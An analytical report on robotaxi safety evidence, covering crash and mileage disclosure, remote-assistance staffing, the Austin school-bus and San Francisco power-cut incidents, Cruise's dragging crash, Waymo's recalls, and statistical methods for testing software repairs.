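Zoox publishes descriptions of its crashes, so outsiders can at least look for patterns in them. Recall notices are another source. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Zoox agreed to a software recall in May 2025 after a crash in Las Vegas. Zoox doesn't publish its driverless mileage, but California requires operators to report theirs to state regulators, according to Virginia's transport department (VDOT). Those reports should cover Zoox's driving in San Francisco but not in Las Vegas.

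### Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide

The federal order applies only to crashes on US roads, so a crash in Wuhan, Shenzhen or Dubai doesn't appear in NHTSA's database. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide mainly promote measures of growth, such as the number of rides, vehicles and cities.

Ride counts are a poor substitute for miles. Apollo Go's 17 million rides would be 51 million passenger miles if the average ride were three miles, but 136 million if it were eight. Neither total includes the empty miles between rides, and a ride count doesn't show how many cars had a safety driver. Even an exact mileage would be little use without a list of the crashes over the same miles.

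Pony.ai has described how it trains its software in simulation, but that doesn't show how safely the cars drive. WeRide's fleet total includes buses and street sweepers, whose crash rates could differ greatly from a robotaxi's. The Wuhan stoppage is evidence of a serious weakness at Apollo Go, but one event isn't enough to calculate a crash rate. From this evidence, nobody outside the three companies can tell whether their robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

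### Wayve and its partners

Wayve has published more about its methods than about results on the road. One of its employees co-wrote Chen and colleagues' framework for safety cases, and its published system diagram includes a separate safety component. Wayve's robotaxi trials with Uber in London were still planned in 2025, so they had not yet produced a driverless record to disclose.

Wayve supplies software to other companies, so it may hold the simulation results while a carmaker holds the brake tests and Uber holds the trip records. A convincing public safety case would need evidence from all three. If a partner first sells the software as a supervised system, the software's crash record will have the same limitation as FSD's.

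### Why companies keep quiet

Publishing data makes an operator easier to criticize, since nobody can calculate a bad crash rate for a company that doesn't disclose its miles. Because Waymo publishes its mileage, IIHS could calculate that its advantage in San Francisco was only 35%. When Tesla removed its redactions, reporters quickly found the crashes involving remote operators.

The company with the worst record has the most to gain from not publishing it. But a safe company with a small fleet may also stay silent for fear of being judged on one or two unlucky crashes, so silence doesn't prove a bad record. When companies don't publish, outsiders make their own estimates, and some of those will be harsh. A company with a good record can distinguish itself by publishing, as Waymo has done.

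A rule that applied to every operator would remove the disadvantage of publishing first. Waymo has supported federal collection of mileage data, according to *Congressman wants to know how often driverless cars block police public transit* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). Waymo can easily support this because it already publishes its mileage and would probably do well in a comparison.

### The RAVE checklist

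Researchers have also tried to agree on how to make such comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) offers 15 recommendations for studying automated vehicles already in service. The researchers included employees of Waymo, IIHS, Swiss Re and several universities. Their main recommendation is to compare similar crashes under similar driving conditions. They also recommend stating the uncertainty, describing exactly which deployment the study covers, and underestimating the system's safety when the best method is unclear.

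Tesla did not match crashes or driving conditions in the comparison behind its ten-times claim. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues also warn against treating tow-away crashes as equivalent for robotaxis and ordinary cars. A light impact can disable a robotaxi's sensors, so the robotaxi may need a tow when an ordinary car could drive home.

The checklist is voluntary, and a researcher can't match driving conditions that a company keeps secret. The checklist has helped prompt work on an international standard, but that work was at an early stage in December 2025. Waymo's researchers also want companies to publish their human benchmarks before their vehicles have driven many miles. Critics could then find errors early, and a company couldn't pick the most flattering comparison after seeing its results.

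### Making mileage reports compulsory

The AV Safety Data Act would require companies to report their mileage every month. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced it in July 2025, and Senator Edward Markey introduced a Senate version in January 2026 (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2026). Companies would have to break down their mileage by model, software version, location, type of road and whether anybody was aboard (PolicySoup, *H.R. 4376 (119th) Bill Overview*). They would also have to report unplanned stops. The bill covers Level 2 systems too, so Tesla would have to report mileage for customers' cars (U.S. Congress, *AV Safety Data Act*). These details would solve much of the problem with today's data, because researchers could compare results on the same kinds of road and see whether a new software version was worse than the last.

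In June 2026, Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require much of this under its existing order, along with the data and methods behind companies' public safety claims. NHTSA had declined in May to add mileage to the order, and it considers marketing claims outside the order's scope.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to the order in its current form. It argues that companies must examine every crash they hear about to decide whether to report it, and that this work will grow as more new cars have Level 2 systems. It wants NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. That would save companies work but remove the federal crash reports that outsiders use to check Tesla's claims about FSD.

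The Alliance also complains, correctly, that crash counts without mileage are of limited use for analysis, which is a good argument for collecting mileage. Doing so should take a robotaxi company little extra work, since its cars already record where they drive. Privacy is a more serious concern, since detailed location records could reveal individual trips. Waymo deals with this by publishing total miles for small areas of the map instead of the routes its cars took.

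The Alliance says it would support a national database for automated vehicles if states and cities could no longer impose their own reporting rules. VDOT warns that weaker federal requirements could lead more states to set up their own programmes. Companies would then have to file different reports in different states, and researchers would have to reconcile them before comparing operators.

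## What do people still do in a driverless service?

A robotaxi company still needs people to respond to the cars' requests for guidance, rescue cars that get stuck, and clean and charge the fleet. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how they use remote staff. Two recent failures, in San Francisco and Austin, had shown that a driverless fleet's safety depends partly on people outside the cars.

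### The staff behind the fleet

Waymo's remote assistants respond when a car sends a request. They may check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a way around an obstacle. A senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

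Waymo also has incident managers on duty around the clock to coordinate its response to emergencies. They can call on more than 100 specialists, according to Waymo (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

When remote staff can't get a car moving, a roadside crew or tow truck has to fetch it, but sometimes the police or fire service has to step in before they arrive. In Austin, a police officer had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo. First responders have intervened in at least six similar incidents, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

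Mechanics, electricians and cleaners get the cars ready for the road at depots. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contractor who worked at several of Waymo's San Francisco depots and whose job included cleaning up feces. Depot work affects safety because a dirty or misaligned sensor gives the software worse data.

### Answering, suggesting and steering

Remote staff can help a car in three ways. They can answer a question for the software, such as whether a road is closed. They can suggest a path, which the software can check against sensor data before following. They can also steer the car themselves, but then a slow connection or a clumsy movement can directly cause a crash.

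Six of the seven companies say their staff don't drive the cars. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the specialists for Aurora's trucks provide only "information or advice". Tesla, the exception, says in its reply to Markey that operators may take direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and driving at up to 10 mph. This can clear a blocked road without waiting for a field crew, but Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In the third, in Houston in May 2026, a car that needed help to leave a dead-end road went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

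Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

The table combines the companies' replies with figures from the inquiry's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Delay here means the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the remote centre.

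| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | not disclosed |
| Zoox | assess the scene, suggest paths | several US centres | 333 at worst |
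| Aurora | give information or advice | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | not disclosed |
| May Mobility | approve or suggest driving choices | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140, 500 at worst |
| Motional | approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Las Vegas | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |

Markey's report treats these differences in delay as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A Tesla could travel 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph. The delay matters much less for a stopped Waymo, because the assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" but doesn't give a worst case, which would be more informative.

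### Staffing, and what companies withheld

In February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, including parked cars. The fleet has since grown to at least 4,000. Waymo declined to give Markey its own ratio of assistants to vehicles.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey objects in his report that they haven't passed a US driving test. Waymo trains them on US road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. The objection is reasonable, since traffic rules differ between countries, but being in the US doesn't guarantee correct answers either, as the wrong answer in the Austin incident came from an assistant in Michigan.

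All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help the cars. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says it would reveal little about the software, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anybody answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that too.

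Outsiders also cannot use the number of staff to work out how often the cars request help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could handle 8,400 an hour. Waymo's cars together were driving about 24,000 miles each hour, so the assistants could handle a request about every three miles. The true rate could be far lower.

Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. This suggests that its software has improved at getting around obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

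The companies also have different rules on fatigue. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. NC State (2026) describes research on how to keep remote operators alert when they monitor several vehicles at once. Waymo avoids some of this problem because its assistants don't watch cars continuously, but each assistant then has only seconds to understand a scene without having seen what led up to it.

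### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes an empty Waymo that approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. After three cars passed the bus, the Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car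 behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

This was one of a series of school-bus violations by Waymo's cars, which had already led to a recall. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the findings, because the NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the image, the wording of the question or the time available could have caused the error. The question also had two parts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

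### When may an answer override caution?

All seven companies told Markey that their driving systems would reject unsafe advice. Markey's report says the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and the doubt is justified when the advice is wrong about a traffic rule. If an assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as a Waymo does in one of the company's videos. In Austin, the lane beside the bus may have been clear. The car had to stay put because of a traffic rule, which the assistant's answer implied didn't apply, and a check for obstacles can't catch that kind of mistake.

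A car could instead treat the answer as evidence and compare it with the cost of being wrong. As an invented example, suppose that passing a bus with active signals is, on average, 10,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should then drive on only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1 in 10,000. An answer of "No" changes the odds as follows:

odds after "No" = odds before × (chance of "No" if active) / (chance of "No" if inactive)

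If the signals are equally likely to be active or inactive, and assistants are right 99% of the time, then after one "No" there is still a 1% chance that the signals are active, about a hundred times the limit. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the chance to about 1 in 9,800, close to the limit, but only if the two assistants make mistakes independently. If both are looking at the same unclear image, they may make the same mistake.

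It makes sense to let one person make the car more cautious at any time, but to require stronger evidence before a person can make it less cautious. For example, a car that has stopped for a school bus could wait until its own sensors show that the bus's stop arms have folded away, or until the bus leaves. School buses rarely stop for long, so waiting does little harm. The same rule would work badly at a junction where the traffic lights have failed, because a stationary car there can block an ambulance.

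### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

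Waymo says in its filing that some signals had failed by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, it began bringing cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), seem to have mistaken stops for vehicles in reporting more than 1,500 stalled cars. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and over 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and first responders moved two more.

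A small number of cars still seriously harmed the emergency response. SFCTA says that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder hotline.

A modest rise in requests can cause long delays if it brings the total above what the staff can handle. Suppose assistants can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 a minute, cars hardly wait. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant. Cars in different places normally need help at different times, but a power cut makes many need it at once.

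Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, as a precaution. They were sensible for one car at one junction, but requests from hundreds of cars overloaded the people answering them. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. His description seems right for the slow reaction, but Waymo had also designed the software to send the requests.

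Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This reduces the load on assistants but also removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings don't show how safely cars cross without that check, because assistants had confirmed some of them. Waymo says it can now bring in more staff during major incidents, but it wouldn't tell the city how many. Zoox told Markey it can reduce the number of robotaxis available when its assistants are overloaded.

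A larger emergency could cut the connection altogether. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over without remote help, but if hundreds did so at once after an earthquake, they could obstruct evacuation routes. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, calls for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews. After Waymo's December repairs, its cars still caused gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and the mayor then asked members of Congress for tougher regulation, Reist reports.

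### Assessing the whole service

Waymo's crash record measures the combined performance of its software, staff and networks under the workload they had at the time. Assistants' answers may have prevented some crashes and contributed to others. The finding that the service has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers still holds, but that record might not last if Waymo doubled the fleet without adding enough staff, even if the software stayed the same.

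The crash record also omits failures like those in Austin and San Francisco, because neither the school bus incident nor the ambulance delay was a collision.

Koopman argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that companies break their own safety case when they say that remote assistants have no role in safety. The Austin incident supports this, because an assistant's one-word wrong answer to a question sent a car past a bus that was loading children. A safety case should therefore state how often assistants answer such questions wrongly and what the car does with those answers. Aurora already has a related requirement. If a specialist doesn't respond, the truck must remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

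The company also needs to test the service under load. The power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance about a month after Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had audited it. An auditor could simulate several hundred requests arriving at once, or disconnect a remote centre, and measure how long the cars block the road.

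## What has gone wrong in service, and have the repairs held?

When one robotaxi makes a dangerous mistake, the operator can change the software in every car it owns, whereas human drivers have to learn the lesson one at a time. That is an advantage only if the change works. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after the company had updated its software to fix each problem. Its former rival Cruise also repaired a serious fault, but shut down before the repair had any real test.

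### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, as did Waymo. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

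Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had classified the crash as a side impact, even though the front of the car had hit the woman. Cruise had designed its cars to leave the lane after a side impact so that they wouldn't block traffic, which is reasonable when the crash is minor. The software had also lost track of the woman, although one of the car's cameras could still see her legs. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

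Cruise staff met several regulators the next day. They planned to show the full video, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise's conduct at the company's request, but a poor internet connection interfered at some meetings. Nobody mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. In 2024, the company admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

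In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and installed software that would have kept the car still after this crash. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million driverless miles. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance is between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven twice as far without discovering the fault.

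The repair was never tested in driverless service. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the danger and the company's misleading account, and Cruise halted driverless operations everywhere two days later. A California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. Some of its cars returned to the road in 2024 with people at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. A company can repair a software fault within weeks, but Cruise found it much harder to regain the trust of regulators who had learned about the dragging from somebody else.

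### School buses

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The car passed the bus's crossing arm near students who were getting off, then passed the stop arm on the other side, according to NHTSA's notice. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

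Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

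The old feature had not caused this problem before, and the new predictions may well have been better on average. The fault appeared only when the two worked together around a stopped school bus, so testing each part separately could have missed it.

Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a repair before the next regular release. The new software reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. With it, the cars no longer gave avoiding blocking the bus priority over staying still. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the repair was complete, so the recall made no further changes to the cars.

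Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off until it could be sure they would obey the law, and that Waymo refused. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether the company had stopped or planned to. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, suggests two other precautions, putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route them away from buses. Any of these would have meant somewhat fewer rides for Waymo. But a pause of a few hours each school day seems a modest sacrifice, since the company already knew that its cars were breaking a law meant to protect children and couldn't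 yet know whether its repair would work.

### Did the school-bus repair work?

The first signs were poor. The Austin district counted five violations in November after Waymo issued an update. The rollout took 12 days, so some may have involved cars without the new software. But by early January, the district's total had reached 20, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo passed a bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that there was no school bus with active signals. Two days later, another Waymo was involved in an incident with a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB.

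On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem. The agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had said every car was repaired. It hasn't yet decided whether the repair was inadequate or what caused the later incidents. The total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny.

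Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, while the period after it may cover most of a school year and part of another. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and March 2026. The cars therefore probably met several times as many stopped school buses after the repair as before it. The repair did not eliminate the violations. The rate per bus could have hardly changed, or it could have fallen a lot even though most of the incidents came later.

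Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to see the violation and report it. Koopman notes that most of the early reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on witnesses. In a city without such cameras, a lack of citations may only mean that violations went unreported.

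Koopman and Waymo also disagree about how the cars compare with people. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and the company has said that its cars were better than people even before the repair. Koopman's rough calculation suggests that they were perhaps ten times worse. Neither has published enough data to compare violations per stopped bus for Waymo's cars and human drivers, which would settle the question. People set a low standard here, and five human drivers passed the same Austin bus as the Waymo on 12 January. But only about 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again, according to Koopman, whereas Waymo's cars kept repeating the violation.

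### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Within six months, its cars had driven into freeway construction zones 13 times. A repair followed, but it did not prevent another 11 incidents in the autumn. The table's events up to June come from Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn counts come from a later filing, as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

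| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | one car drives past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | five more cars do the same |
| 18 May | seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | every driverless car receives new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | eight closed-lane incidents, even with the new software |
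| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars got information about planned closures and responded to them. The seven entries in the Bay Area happened a month later. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars involved, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

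Waymo says its cars entered the construction zones either because the software failed to recognise the zone or because it gave too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard and steered between the cones to do so. The June update was meant to correct both problems and to slow the car whenever it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

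According to the filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that rides resumed later, starting in Phoenix. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. The cars probably drove without passengers in between.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo on Highway 280 tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Waymo sent out an update that day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to a filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty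 Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more Waymos drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department stressed that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

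The two November recalls are at different stages. For closed lanes, Waymo is still working on a remedy and is keeping its cars off freeways for now, which prevents the fault but also suspends freeway service. The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November, and there is no public evidence yet on how well it works.

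It is unclear whether the autumn entries had the same cause as those in the spring. The June update may have dealt with the situations engineers had studied but not with others that were outwardly similar. The November recall also covers cars with Waymo's newer sixth-generation driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth generation.

### Why the recalls cover different numbers of cars

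The federal filings on these problems give four different fleet counts, mainly because Waymo's fleet was growing and each filing covers a different part of it.

| Filing | Vehicles | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | fifth-generation driverless cars that had run the faulty software |
| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving, as of May |
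| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 | not explained |
| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 each | apparently the whole driverless fleet, fifth and sixth generations |

The 2,895 cars in the query are probably those from the December recall that were still in service, and the other 172 had probably been retired or damaged. NHTSA hasn't confirmed this. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes one report that gives 3,871 for the November recalls. That is the June figure, so somebody probably copied it from the earlier filing.

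These numbers count cars with defective software, not failures. The filings list 100% of the cars as affected because every car with the same software has the same defect, even though only a small number ever passed a school bus or entered a closed lane.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Unlike in the other cases, the car did much of what it should have done. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone when the girl got out of a car in stopped traffic and ran across the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost at once. She had minor injuries. Waymo says its car had slowed to under 6 mph when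 it hit her.

Waymo also ran the situation through its model of an attentive human driver, and said that such a driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference is plausible, since a computer can start braking sooner than a person can move a foot to the pedal. But the model starts at the Waymo's own speed, so the comparison doesn't address the critics' objection that a careful person would have been driving more slowly.

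There were good reasons to slow down. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA (2026). The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and it hit the girl only about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough.

A rough calculation shows how much the speed mattered. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of a car's speed:

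*u*² − *v*² = 2*as*

Here *u* is the speed when braking starts, *v* the speed at impact, *a* the deceleration and *s* the braking distance. By Waymo's figures, braking reduced the square of the car's speed in mph by 17² − 6² = 253, which is enough to stop a car travelling at √253, or about 15.9 mph. A Waymo doing 15 mph that started braking equally hard at the same spot would therefore have stopped before it reached her.

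The attentive human in Waymo's model reduced the squared speed by only 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver could have stopped in time only from about 10 mph. The actual figures are slightly higher in both cases, because a slower car also travels less far before the brakes come on. Some parents drive past a school at 10 or 12 mph at drop-off time, but many don't. The Waymo probably reacted better than a person would have, but it hadn't approached the school as cautiously as a careful driver might.

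### Why crash totals miss these faults

Waymo's crash statistics include the Santa Monica collision because the car touched someone and she was hurt. They omit all the school-bus violations and closed-lane entries, although most people would consider driving past a bus while a student is crossing to be much worse driving. A crash count includes such mistakes only when they coincide with bad luck, such as a child being in the car's path or a worker standing in the closed lane.

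Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where its benchmark predicted 93. If one of the Austin violations had injured a child, the count would have risen to 8, and the reduction would have shrunk by only about one percentage point. The statistics would still have correctly shown a fleet far safer than human drivers, even though the defect was real.

Unlike human errors, faults like these are also shared across the fleet. When one Waymo misreads some cones, every other Waymo that arrives in similar conditions may do the same. The 13 spring incidents happened on only three days, and three cars entered the Burlingame closure on the same day. A fleet several times larger could have many more incidents in a single night.

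Sharing alerts across the fleet can also help. After the first car entered the closure near Burlingame, an alert could have kept the other two out if Waymo had detected the mistake quickly enough. Such an alert needs no retraining and would work even if engineers didn't yet know the cause. Waymo already has a similar system for planned closures, but it depends on knowing about the closure in advance.

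The worst Cruise and Waymo faults in this section also share a cause. The software gave priority to a rule that is usually sensible, so the car moved when it should have stayed still or kept out of an area. Cruise's car pulled over to avoid blocking traffic, Waymo's cars drove off to avoid blocking a bus, and some of them went between cones to avoid another hazard. Engineers have to repair this kind of fault by changing when the rule applies, which is harder to get right than deleting it. They can't delete it because a car that never clears the way will sooner or later block an ambulance.

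Retraining can fail to fix a problem for several reasons. The new examples may cover the incidents that engineers know about but not slightly different ones. A later release can bring an old fault back. The same outward mistake can also have a second cause that the repair doesn't address, such as the assistant's wrong answer on 12 January. Koopman points out that a company also can't rely on miles driven before a release to reveal a fault that the release introduces. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the violations.

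### How to test a repair

A company can test a repair directly by counting encounters with the hazard instead of miles. Suppose the repaired software still fails in a share *p* of its encounters with stopped school buses. If the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. So 3,000 clean encounters show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This is the rule of three again, with buses in place of miles. If the car fails during the test, it needs a longer run to support the same claim:

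| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 encounters | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A much smaller test can be misleading. Software that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 61% chance of getting through 500 without a mistake. This may be why an honest company announces a repair too early. If the old version failed in 2% of encounters, 150 clean ones are enough to show that the new version is better, but not that the fault is gone.

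The right target for the failure rate depends on the size of the fleet. As an invented example, if Waymo's cars met 2,000 stopped school buses a week, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean two violations a week. To expect less than one violation in a school year of about 36 weeks, Waymo would need a rate below 1 in 72,000, and about 216,000 encounters without a violation to demonstrate it. Few companies could stage that many. They could simulate them, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulated buses and children were.

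The encounters also have to differ. Replaying one recorded encounter with a bus 3,000 times tests a single situation, and three cars that pass the same set of cones within an hour are closer to one test than to three. A good set would vary the type of bus, the road layout, the light, the traffic and the behaviour of other drivers, including some who pass the bus illegally. It should also include cases in which the car asks a remote assistant for help and gets a wrong answer.

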